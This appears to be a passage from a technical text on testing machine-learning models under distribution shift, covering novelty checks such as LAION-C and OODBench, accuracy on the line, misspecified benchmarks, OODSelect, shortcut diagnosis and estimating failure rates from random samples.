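A simplified case shows why. Suppose each example consists of 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new example is typically about 10 units from the centre, since 10 is the square root of 100. The distance each training example extends in the direction of the new one is a random draw from the same bell curve, and the largest of a million draws is usually about 5. All the training examples therefore fall short of the new one in that direction, and so does their hull. It would take about 10^23 training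 examples before one typically reached 10.

The new example in this calculation comes from the same distribution as the training data. An ordinary i.i.d. test set would also fall outside the hull, so falling outside it does not show that a test is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation about i.i.d. data. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that this definition of interpolation is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

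The answer also depends on the representation, as it does for other measures. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, studied the last hidden layer of typical networks, just before the output. Activity there could be described with far fewer dimensions, and in this smaller space most test examples were inside the hull of the training data. Bonnasse-Gahot still agreed that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

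Li, Rubungo and colleagues describe a test as interpolation when the training data are dense around the test examples. Papers define "interpolation" and "extrapolation" differently, so readers should check which definition a paper uses.

### Image distortions after web-scale training

Models trained on much of the web pose a harder problem because their training data include so many kinds of example. The blur, noise and other distortions in ImageNet-C were new to models trained only on ImageNet. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions, and easily found pictures with similar blur, noise and compression faults. A model trained on that collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from such pictures.

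The researchers designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- a mosaic, in which other photographs of a similar colour replace each part of the picture
- glitches, in which strips of the picture and its colours are out of place
- short vertical lines, which replace the fine detail
- a clutter of geometric shapes on top of the picture
- stickers, which are small patches cut from other photographs
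- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares

They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and chairs, and produced more than 130,000 test images.

They offered three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C. First, their search showed that ImageNet-C's distortions were common in LAION. Second, models whose scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C differed widely on LAION-C, and most did much worse. Third, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of the features that a network extracts from two collections of images, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

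This evidence is comparative, so it does not show that the new distortions are absent from the web. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established styles, so LAION probably contains some examples. Difficulty is also ambiguous evidence of novelty, since a distortion can be hard just because it destroys information in the picture.

The researchers checked this last possibility by training one model further on about 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on pictures with vertical lines and from 24.6 to 67.4 per cent on pictures with stickers, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information for much better answers. The gain is also some evidence that the distortions were new to the model, since a model already trained on many such pictures would have gained less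 from more of them. On the checkerboard, accuracy rose only from 88.2 to 97.8 per cent, so that distortion was either less new or easier to handle.

Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and guessing would score about 6%. The best model in each row is the best of the 18 whose scores the paper lists.

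| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitches | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Checkerboard | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

EVA, a large image classifier, had the highest overall score. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 54.1, about the same as the best person. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at recognising distorted pictures. But the models may not be recognising the objects the way people do. The stickers cover 66 to 92 per cent of the object, depending on the strength, and Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models use whatever background remains visible.

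The choice of test also changed the ranking of the models. In a comparison of 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66. If there are no ties, the two tests rank about 17 per cent of model pairs in opposite orders.

LAION is only a stand-in for the training data of many of these models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so the evidence applies to GPT-4o only if those data resemble LAION in the relevant ways. The test images will also not stay novel indefinitely. The researchers published them and asked developers not to train on them, but a later model may learn from copies or similar pictures. A claim that a benchmark is out-of-distribution should therefore include the date of the check.

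### Removing a whole style from the training data

Researchers who have the training data can remove a category and train a new model without it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) did this to find out why CLIP recognises objects in drawings and paintings so well. CLIP might have learned from photographs what objects look like in general, or it might have learned from many drawings and paintings in its training data.

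An earlier study by some of the same researchers had removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well, which seemed to support the first explanation. But this removed only near-copies of the test sketches and left all the other sketches in the training set. The researchers examined the reduced training set and found that at least 6.4 per cent of it was still renditions, their term for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images.

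To remove the whole style, they started with about 200 million deduplicated images from LAION. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural (fine, realistic texture), rendition (flat or simplified texture) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels and set a high confidence threshold, aiming for 98 per cent of the accepted images to be correct. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The threshold discarded more than half of the natural images, but purity mattered more than size for this purpose.

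They also labelled samples from the standard test sets and found that several of the sets contained images of the wrong style. Some of the "renditions" were photographs, which would be easier for a model trained on photographs. They used the classifiers to clean the test sets as well.

They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large collections. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, in per cent:

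| Training data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions did as well as the others on natural images, but on most of the rendition test sets its accuracy was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample. This ratio was similar for training sets of between 4 million and 57 million images. Most of CLIP's success on renditions therefore came from having trained on them. The model still generalised somewhat, since 17.8 per cent is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

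Even the 17.8 per cent may be slightly too high. In a separate check, about 5 per cent of the images that the classifier accepted as natural were not natural, which would be almost 3 million of the 57 million. Most of these may be ambiguous images rather than renditions, but they could still have taught the model something about simplified textures.

The study implies that searching the training data for copies of the test examples can show that a model has not memorised the answers, but not that the kind of example is new. The same applies to tests made after a model's training ended. If a test uses sketches drawn since then, the training data cannot contain them but could still contain millions of other sketches.

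### Arguing for novelty when the training data are undisclosed

Few evaluators can repeat this experiment, because many developers disclose little about their training data and retraining a large model is expensive. Lin and colleagues tried to show indirectly that the pictures in OODBench are out-of-distribution for current vision-language models, including closed ones.

Lin and colleagues began with ordinary collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each label matched its picture. A picture and label became a candidate for the benchmark if their score was below 0.05 or if another label scored higher. Pairs selected by both models went into the hard set. People then checked a sample. A selected object might be a partly hidden chair in the background of a birthday party photograph.

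The argument that these pairs are out-of-distribution has three parts. The first concerns 50 open models whose makers had listed their training data, which included COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. Lin and colleagues selected pairs from COCO's training photographs by the same rules, and checked whether any text accompanying each photograph in a model's training data mentioned the selected object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the text did so for at most 5 per cent of the pairs. They could be confident of a 2 per cent limit for only 27 models.

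They then compared the pairs from COCO's training photographs with the pairs from its validation photographs, which the benchmark uses. They found the two sets statistically equivalent within a small tolerance, so they applied the result for the first set to the second. Finally, they showed that two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini, did much worse on the selected pairs than on ordinary ones, with drops similar in size to those of two open models. GPT-4o's accuracy was 65.1 per cent on the selected pairs and 92.0 per cent on ordinary ones.

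The audit shows that the training text rarely mentioned these objects in these photographs. This is a much narrower kind of novelty than "out-of-distribution" suggests. The caption of the party photograph may not mention the chair, but the model may have learned about chairs from thousands of other pictures, including some where a chair is partly hidden. Captions usually describe a picture's main subject, so a procedure that selects objects weakly connected to it will tend to find objects that captions omit.

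The equivalence test is even evidence that, as far as the images are concerned, the test data lie within the training data. If the selected validation photographs have the same distribution as the selected training photographs, and the models trained on the latter, then the test images are i.i.d. with part of the training images. Training included this kind of image but lacked the mention of the object.

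Lin and colleagues treat the 50 models as separate cases when they estimate how many similar models would pass, but seven of them are different sizes of InternVL2.5. Models from one family tend to share training data, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

The evidence is weakest for the closed models. We would expect GPT-4o's accuracy to drop if the objects were new to it, but also if they were familiar and hard to see. The second explanation is likely because these labels were selected after two vision models gave them low scores, while the ordinary pairs were those left after low-scoring pairs were removed. An evaluator could separate the explanations by comparing common and rare objects of the same size and visibility. Testing people would also help. If their accuracy fell by a similar amount, visibility would probably be part of the cause.

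A car that overlooks a partly hidden pedestrian is dangerous whether or not its training data contained similar cases. But the remedy depends on the cause. A developer might collect more examples if the training data had too few, or use sharper images if the objects were too small to see.

### Language models with known training data

Typing errors show more directly why a drop in accuracy is weak evidence of novelty. *At the Edge of Understanding*, the study that trained a small language model on clean children's stories, also tested larger models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When 5 per cent of the words in the questions contained a typo, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent. Accuracy fell even though both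 models had almost certainly encountered many typos in training, since typos are common on the web.

The researchers could be much more confident that typos were new to the small model, which had 25 million parameters and learned only from the stories, a total of 650 million tokens, or pieces of text. Each token was a single character. Most language models use larger tokens, and a typo can also change how a word divides into them. With single characters, the researchers could vary the number of typos without changing anything else in the test.

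They then looked for signs of novelty inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which should be active at once. When every word in a story contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more features were active in one layer than for clean text, and the number rose steadily with the share of misspelt words. An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity might therefore be able to rank inputs by how unusual they are for the model without seeing its training data. However, the number of active features also rose with typos in Llama, to which typos were not new. A high count therefore indicates that an input is unusual for the model, but not that the training data contained nothing like it.

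Training a model from scratch is the clearest way to tell whether test data are new to it, but the results may not apply to the model people will use. A small model trained only on children's stories may fail on typos that a large model handles easily, or use different methods for the same task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had some evidence that their result would hold for larger training sets, because the effect of removing renditions stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. A designer who relies on a small model can do a similar check by training models of several sizes and comparing the results.

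## Checking that the test exposes the weakness it targets

Test data can be new to a model without exposing its weakness. If a designer photographs cows and camels on another continent, but nearly all the cows are on grass and the camels on sand, as in the training data, a classifier that relies on the background will still do well. The designer therefore has to check that the shift exposes the weakness the test is meant to find. Some evidence suggests that this check hardly matters for ranking models, because those that do best on ordinary data also tend to do best on shifted data.

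### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) measured the accuracy of a wide range of models on held-out data from the training distribution (ordinary accuracy) and on shifted data (shifted accuracy). When the models were plotted by these two accuracies, the points lay close to a rising line. The correlation was strong for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic object-pose task.

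The line is straight only after a change of scale. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a later paper that disputes what the pattern means, give the condition as

|Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε

for every model in the comparison. Here a is a constant, and ε is the largest deviation allowed. The function Φ⁻¹, known as the probit, converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. An improvement from 84 to 97.7 per cent therefore counts as much as one from 50 to 84.

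If this pattern always held, a hospital choosing between five models could pick the one with the best ordinary score without knowing anything about the deployment distribution. A shift can reverse a ranking, as the shape-and-colour calculation showed, but such reversals would be rare in practice. The hospital still wouldn't know how accurate its chosen model would be, because the line is higher for some shifts than for others. On ImageNetV2, for example, the ranking hardly changed but every model lost accuracy.

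Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, found a more mixed picture. They started with nine types of network that had already learned from ImageNet, and trained more than 31,000 versions of them further on other image datasets. From 36 datasets they formed 172 pairs, each with one dataset for training and another, with the same classes, for the shifted test. They saw four typical patterns:

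- a rising line, as in the earlier work, but only for some of the pairs
- a vertical line, where models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy, usually close to 100 per cent, differed widely on the shifted data
- a horizontal line near the bottom of the chart, where every model did very badly on the shifted data
- a cloud of points with no clear trend

In the vertical case, the developer can't use the ordinary test to choose a model. The networks' order on the shifted datasets seemed largely random, which suggests the problem wasn't just that the ordinary test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If it had been, the same networks should have done best on every shifted dataset.

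Wenzel and colleagues never found that models with higher ordinary accuracy systematically did worse on the shifted data. They concluded that maximising ordinary accuracy is still a good strategy. It predicted shifted accuracy better than any other measure that needs only the ordinary dataset. Scores on artificially blurred or noisy pictures behaved much like ordinary accuracy and may not predict performance under natural shifts much better. Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task was a better predictor, which gives designers a reason to test several shifts even if none matches deployment.

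### When the shift leaves the shortcut useful

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many shifted datasets leave harmful spurious correlations largely intact, so a model that relies on them loses little accuracy. They call such tests misspecified. This would explain the lack of falling lines, though another possible explanation is that spurious correlations rarely do harm. It would also explain why ordinary training did as well in DomainBed as the methods designed to resist spurious correlations.

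Stanford HAI's article on the work describes a misspecified benchmark as one on which models that use all the correlations in the training data still generalise well. A well-specified test should do the opposite. Let f_all be the best model that uses every pattern in the training data, and f_task the best model that uses only patterns belonging to the task. On ordinary data, f_all does at least as well as f_task. The test exposes the weakness if

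shifted accuracy of f_task > shifted accuracy of f_all

To achieve this, the shift must either reverse the spurious correlation or make it sufficiently weak relative to the noise, according to an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024).

A small example shows how weak the spurious correlation must be in the test. Suppose the right answer y is equally often +1 or −1, and a model sees two measurements. The first, s, is relevant to the task and equals 0.9y plus noise. The second, z, is spurious and equals 1.2y plus noise in training. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In training, the best classifier that uses both measurements predicts the sign of 0.9s + 1.2z and is right 93 per cent of the time,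 while the best classifier that uses only s is right 82 per cent.

In the shifted test, z equals ry plus noise, where the designer chooses r. The first classifier's accuracy becomes Φ((0.81 + 1.2r)/1.5), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The second classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

| Strength of the spurious correlation in the test (r) | Uses s and z | Uses s only |
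|---|---|---|
| 1.2, as in training | 93% | 82% |
| 0.6, half as strong | 85% | 82% |
| 0.45 | 82% | 82% |
| 0, no correlation | 71% | 82% |
| −1.2, reversed | 34% | 82% |

The test is well-specified only if r is below 0.45. When the correlation is half as strong as in training, the first classifier loses almost nine points of accuracy but still beats the classifier without the weakness. A developer who used this test to choose between them would choose the wrong one. A drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a test exposes the weakness it targets.

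The table also suggests setting r to zero instead of reversing the correlation. Methods could exploit the reversed answers in VQA-CP by betting against the usual answer, but when r is zero, neither following z nor betting against it helps. However, the gap between the two classifiers is then only 11 points instead of 48, so the designer needs more test examples to measure it reliably.

Whether a reversal exposes the weakness also depends on the training data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested this with Colored MNIST. When colour had the same relation to the answer in all the training sets, existing methods did much worse on the reversed set than on the others. Adding a training set with the relation in the usual direction didn't change this, but adding one with the relation reversed brought the worst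 accuracy much closer to the typical one. A designer should therefore check whether the training data already contain many examples that contradict the spurious correlation.

### What a line can and cannot prove

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They also audit datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of shifted datasets, and find that most show accuracy on the line and only a few are well-specified. They recommend that researchers measuring robustness to spurious correlations prioritize datasets that don't show accuracy on the line and avoid averaging scores over datasets.

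A line is better treated as a warning than as proof, because it also depends on which models the evaluator compares. In the example with s and z, suppose three models all give z the weight that works best on the training data, but differ in how clearly they can measure s. If the strength of s is 0.6 for one model, 0.9 for the next and 1.2 for the last, their ordinary accuracies are 91, 93 and 96 per cent. On a test with r = 0, they score 61, 71 and 80 per cent. Accuracy on the shifted test rises with ordinary accuracy, although each model would do better on the shifted test if it ignored z.

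The lack of a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't prove that a test is good either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer, can be enough to remove this correlation or make it negative. A designer who took a negative correlation as evidence that the test was well-specified might only have found mislabelled data.

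Researchers also disagree about what counts as spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention the view, which they associate with Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate across datasets. If a background feature helps in every hospital tested, a new hospital might reasonably want a model that uses it. This argument is fair when the test is meant to predict performance at similar hospitals. It is weaker when the developer claims that the model recognises the disease itself, because a test that leaves the background informative can't check that claim.

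Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest finding better tests through natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change the world in a way that may break a correlation. For instance, a model might learn from medical records which patients need urgent care. If patients with video appointments nearly always had minor complaints before 2020, the model could treat a video appointment as a sign of good health. That pattern would break when lockdowns moved most appointments to video, while the symptoms of a heart attack would stay the same.

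A pandemic can break correlations that no designer had thought of, and the resulting data are real. But it also brings a new disease and a different mix of patients, so a fall in accuracy may have several causes. The designer still has to show that the correlation of interest changed enough to expose the weakness the test targets.

### Failures hidden in an average

Even when accuracy on a shifted dataset rises closely with ordinary accuracy, the dataset may contain many examples on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to find these examples. They first trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, varying the type of network, its starting point and its settings. They then recorded each model's ordinary accuracy and which shifted examples it classified correctly.

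OODSelect then looks for a subset of S shifted examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ordinary accuracy. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the intended size, and λ sets how strictly. The researchers repeated the search for many sizes. The table shows the largest subset they reported for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, their threshold for a falling line:

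| Dataset | Task | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormal finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
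| Terra Incognita | Ten classes of wildlife picture | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the shifted examples and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. The signs can differ because a large gain on a few examples can outweigh a small loss on many. If a better model loses 2 points on 77 per cent of the X-rays and gains 15 points on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.9 points.

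MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another. This figure describes average accuracy over the selected group, so it can be much larger than the share of patients on whom the best models do worse. An X-ray that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's score, so the search can include it while barely changing the correlation. Suppose weaker models do better on 10 per cent of the X-rays, stronger models do better on 20 per cent, and all models do equally well on the remaining 70 per cent. A subset combining the 10 per cent and the 70 per cent could then show accuracy falling as models get stronger, although the stronger models do worse on only 10 per cent of all the X-rays.

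### Whether the search creates its own result

OODSelect chooses examples because good models fail on them, so its finding that good models fail might seem inevitable. A search through enough examples can find some that the stronger models in any collection got wrong by chance.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guarded against chance patterns mainly by using separate models to choose the examples and to measure the final correlation. A pattern due to luck among the first models should disappear among the others. Because similar networks may make similar mistakes, they also repeated the experiment with whole families of networks kept on one side of the split. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the researchers' conclusions.

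The paper also compares OODSelect with other ways of choosing examples. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect does not simply choose the hardest examples. Choosing the pictures farthest from the training data in CLIP's representation often gave a positive correlation. On PACS, for example, the ten farthest pictures had a correlation of 0.52. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor way to find this kind of weakness.

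The chest X-rays came with medical information that helps to describe the subset. About the same share had no abnormal finding (39 per cent of the subset and 38 per cent of the full set), but the label "Pleural Other" was more common in the subset, at 68 per cent compared with 61 per cent overall. This label covers some conditions of the lining around the lungs. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences are modest and don't identify the feature that misleads the models. For photographs, the researchers asked other AI models to describe what set the subsets apart and got suggestions such as "frost" and "motion blur", but the results were inconsistent.

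These controls make chance an unlikely explanation, but wrong labels remain a possible one. If an X-ray is mislabelled, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. New models would repeat this pattern, so testing on separate models doesn't rule out wrong labels. A designer who uses OODSelect should have experts check the labels in a sample of the selected examples.

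The subsets are also specific to a particular training set. Among vision-language models that the researchers had not trained on these datasets, those with higher ordinary accuracy generally did better on the selected examples too, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This is some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause, since the better vision-language models should also have lost points on mislabelled pictures. It does not show that these models are robust. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that the ordinary and the selected examples may both be out-of-distribution for them, or may both have been in their training data.

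### Benchmarks that disagree

Designers can also compare a new test with existing ones. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examines published results for 22 training methods on benchmarks for spurious correlations. These benchmarks usually report worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In Waterbirds, for example, each group combines a type of bird with a background, and water birds usually appear over water.

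The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. The standard deviation of the methods' scores was about 6 points on both benchmarks, so the methods weren't bunched at the top of either scale.

NICO++ and Waterbirds may test different things. *NICO++* (2023) measured nine datasets and found that its own had the lowest concept shift and the highest covariate shift, which it presented as a strength. So NICO++ probably tests mainly whether a model still works in unfamiliar surroundings, while Waterbirds tests whether it relies on a misleading correlation. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

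Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **Ordinary training fails.** A model trained by ERM should be much less accurate on some groups than on others. They measure the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **The benchmark separates methods.** Different methods should get different worst-group scores. They measure the standard deviation of these scores across methods.
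- **Similar benchmarks agree.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

To apply the third criterion, they needed a measure of similarity. They use a statistic K, which measures how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

K = log [P(right answers | reweighted model) / P(right answers | ERM model)]

Both probabilities are computed on test examples from the worst group. The reweighted model is the same network, trained with more weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the correlation. If the ERM model gives the right answer for a picture a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted model gives it 0.6, K for that picture is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A K near zero means discouraging the use of the correlation made little difference.

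K depends on the model as well as the data. A network that receives only greyscale images cannot use colour, however strongly colour predicts the answer, so counting how often a colour and an answer occur together would overstate the problem. Bell and colleagues checked K by altering existing benchmarks. K rose when they strengthened the correlation and fell when they added noise to the background. It became less reliable when they added errors to the labels for the spurious feature.

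The last column below measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks declines as the difference between their K values grows. A higher number is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
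| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet pictures for studying the effect of backgrounds, failed all three criteria. MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can tell how one sentence relates to another, passed the first two but failed the third. So did Animals vs. Plants, which Bell and colleagues built as a control. Its spurious feature is whether the picture comes from Asia or Europe, and a simple classifier could do no better than chance at telling which. MultiNLI is the more worrying case, because a designer who checked only the first two criteria would have thought it a good benchmark.

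The third criterion compares each benchmark with the others, so a new test that revealed a problem all the existing ones missed might look invalid. A low value is therefore a reason to investigate what the test measures, but a weaker reason to discard it than a failure on the first criterion.

### Checks to run before release

When the designer knows which spurious feature to worry about, the most direct check is to build a model that has the weakness. For the cow-and-camel test, the designer can train one classifier on pictures with the animals painted out and another on animals cut out of their backgrounds. If the background classifier does as well as the animal classifier on the shifted test, the designer should change the test.

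A check that takes less work uses examples in which the cue and the right answer disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. Suppose a director's name usually appears in favourable film reviews. The method measures how often the classifier calls unfavourable reviews favourable when they mention the name, and compares this with the rate when they don't. If the classifier is wrong on 40 of 200 reviews with the name and 100 of 2,000 without it, the rates are 20 and 5 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The name may still occur alongside other misleading words, so UNMASK uses this comparison only as a screen before generating altered texts. The number of unfavourable reviews that mention the name is also useful to a test designer, because a test with few of them cannot expose the weakness.

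Changing only the cue gives stronger evidence of whether a model relies on it. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to fool identity checks, explains that this is necessary because almost any model gets worse when conditions change, even if it learned the right features. Reliance on a shortcut, by contrast, causes a selective failure. If a classifier recognises a cow on grass but calls the same cow a camel once the designer replaces the grass with sand, the error can't be due to difficult lighting or an unusual breed.

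Designers can also compare models' test scores with weaknesses that other researchers have documented in those models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) do this for question answering in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* If models known to rely heavily on a shortcut do as well on the new test as models that don't, the test isn't measuring that reliance.

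Some checks don't require the designer to name the spurious feature in advance. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) measures how sensitive a trained model is to each input feature in several environments, such as different hospitals. Under the method's assumptions, sensitivity stays constant across environments for features that cause the outcome and varies for spurious ones. The main assumption is that the environments differ mostly in their spurious features, and the designer has to judge from knowledge of the subject whether this holds.

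| Check | Must the designer know the spurious feature? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Models built with and without the weakness | Yes | Suitable training data |
| *UNMASK*'s screen | It must be on a list of candidate cues | Examples in which cue and answer disagree |
| Changing only the cue | Yes | A way to edit the cue without altering the rest |
| Comparison with documented weaknesses | Yes | Models whose reliance on the shortcut is known |
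| Bell and colleagues' criteria and K | Yes, with a group label for each example | Several training methods and other benchmarks |
| Sensitivity across environments | No | Separate input features and several suitable environments |
| Chart of ordinary and shifted accuracy | No | Many varied models |
| OODSelect | No | Hundreds or thousands of models |

A designer with no particular feature in mind can start with the chart and, if the models are available, OODSelect. If a subset has a falling line, its examples may suggest a cue, which the designer can then test by editing it. Finding no such subset is weaker evidence, because both methods depend on differences between models and will miss a shortcut that every model relies on to the same degree.

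## Drawing the test from real use

A developer who already runs the model, or a pilot version of it, can test it on a random sample of the inputs it receives, without knowing how they differ from the training data. Suppose cameras on dairy farms send a model 10,000 pictures a day. The developer can pick 100 of them at random, ask a person to name the animal in each, and count the model's mistakes.

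Hubinger and Shah disagreed about how much the no-free-lunch theorem matters, but they agreed on why this works. If the validation data and the deployment data are i.i.d., the error rate on the validation data is a good estimate of the error rate in deployment, wherever the training data came from. Shah added that developers still want training data from the same distribution, because that makes the model perform well. A model trained only on sunny pastures may do badly in a dark barn, but testing it on a random sample of barn pictures will show how badly. The sample is enough to estimate that error rate without identifying the deployment distribution.

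### From a sample to a failure rate

The tester picks cases at random from those the model handled, gets the correct answer for each, and works out the share the model got wrong. As in an ordinary test, the sample size determines the precision. If the model made 60 mistakes in 3,000 cases, its true error rate is probably between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent.

When the sample contains no failures, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, the same limit as for a kind of picture that never appears in a sample. If the model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. For 3,000 cases the limit, with 95 per cent confidence, is 0.1 per cent. A model with that failure rate would still fail 100,000 times in 100 million uses. The table gives the corresponding limits when the sample does contain failures:

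| Failures in 3,000 random cases | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 160,000 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 260,000 |
| 10 | 0.57% | 570,000 |

Medicine has long used the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, explains that regulators require it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial and that it also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 cases are in Welsh and none of them fail, the failure rate in Welsh could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

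A tester who requires no failures can also reject a good model. If the true failure rate is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 will contain no failures only 22 per cent of the time. Testing 17,000 cases and allowing up to ten failures gives the same limit of 0.1 per cent, and this model would pass about three times in four.

To show a much lower limit, such as fewer than one failure in a million, the tester needs 3 million cases without a failure. If a person takes two minutes to check each one, that is about 50 years of full-time work. Automatic marking makes such numbers feasible for some tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tests language models on questions that a program generates from templates, and reports an upper limit of 5.3 failures in a million for templates on which a model never failed.

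Another way to study rare failures is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that has drawn only refusals may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. The researchers estimated this chance for each prompt and studied how the highest chances rise as the number of prompts grows.

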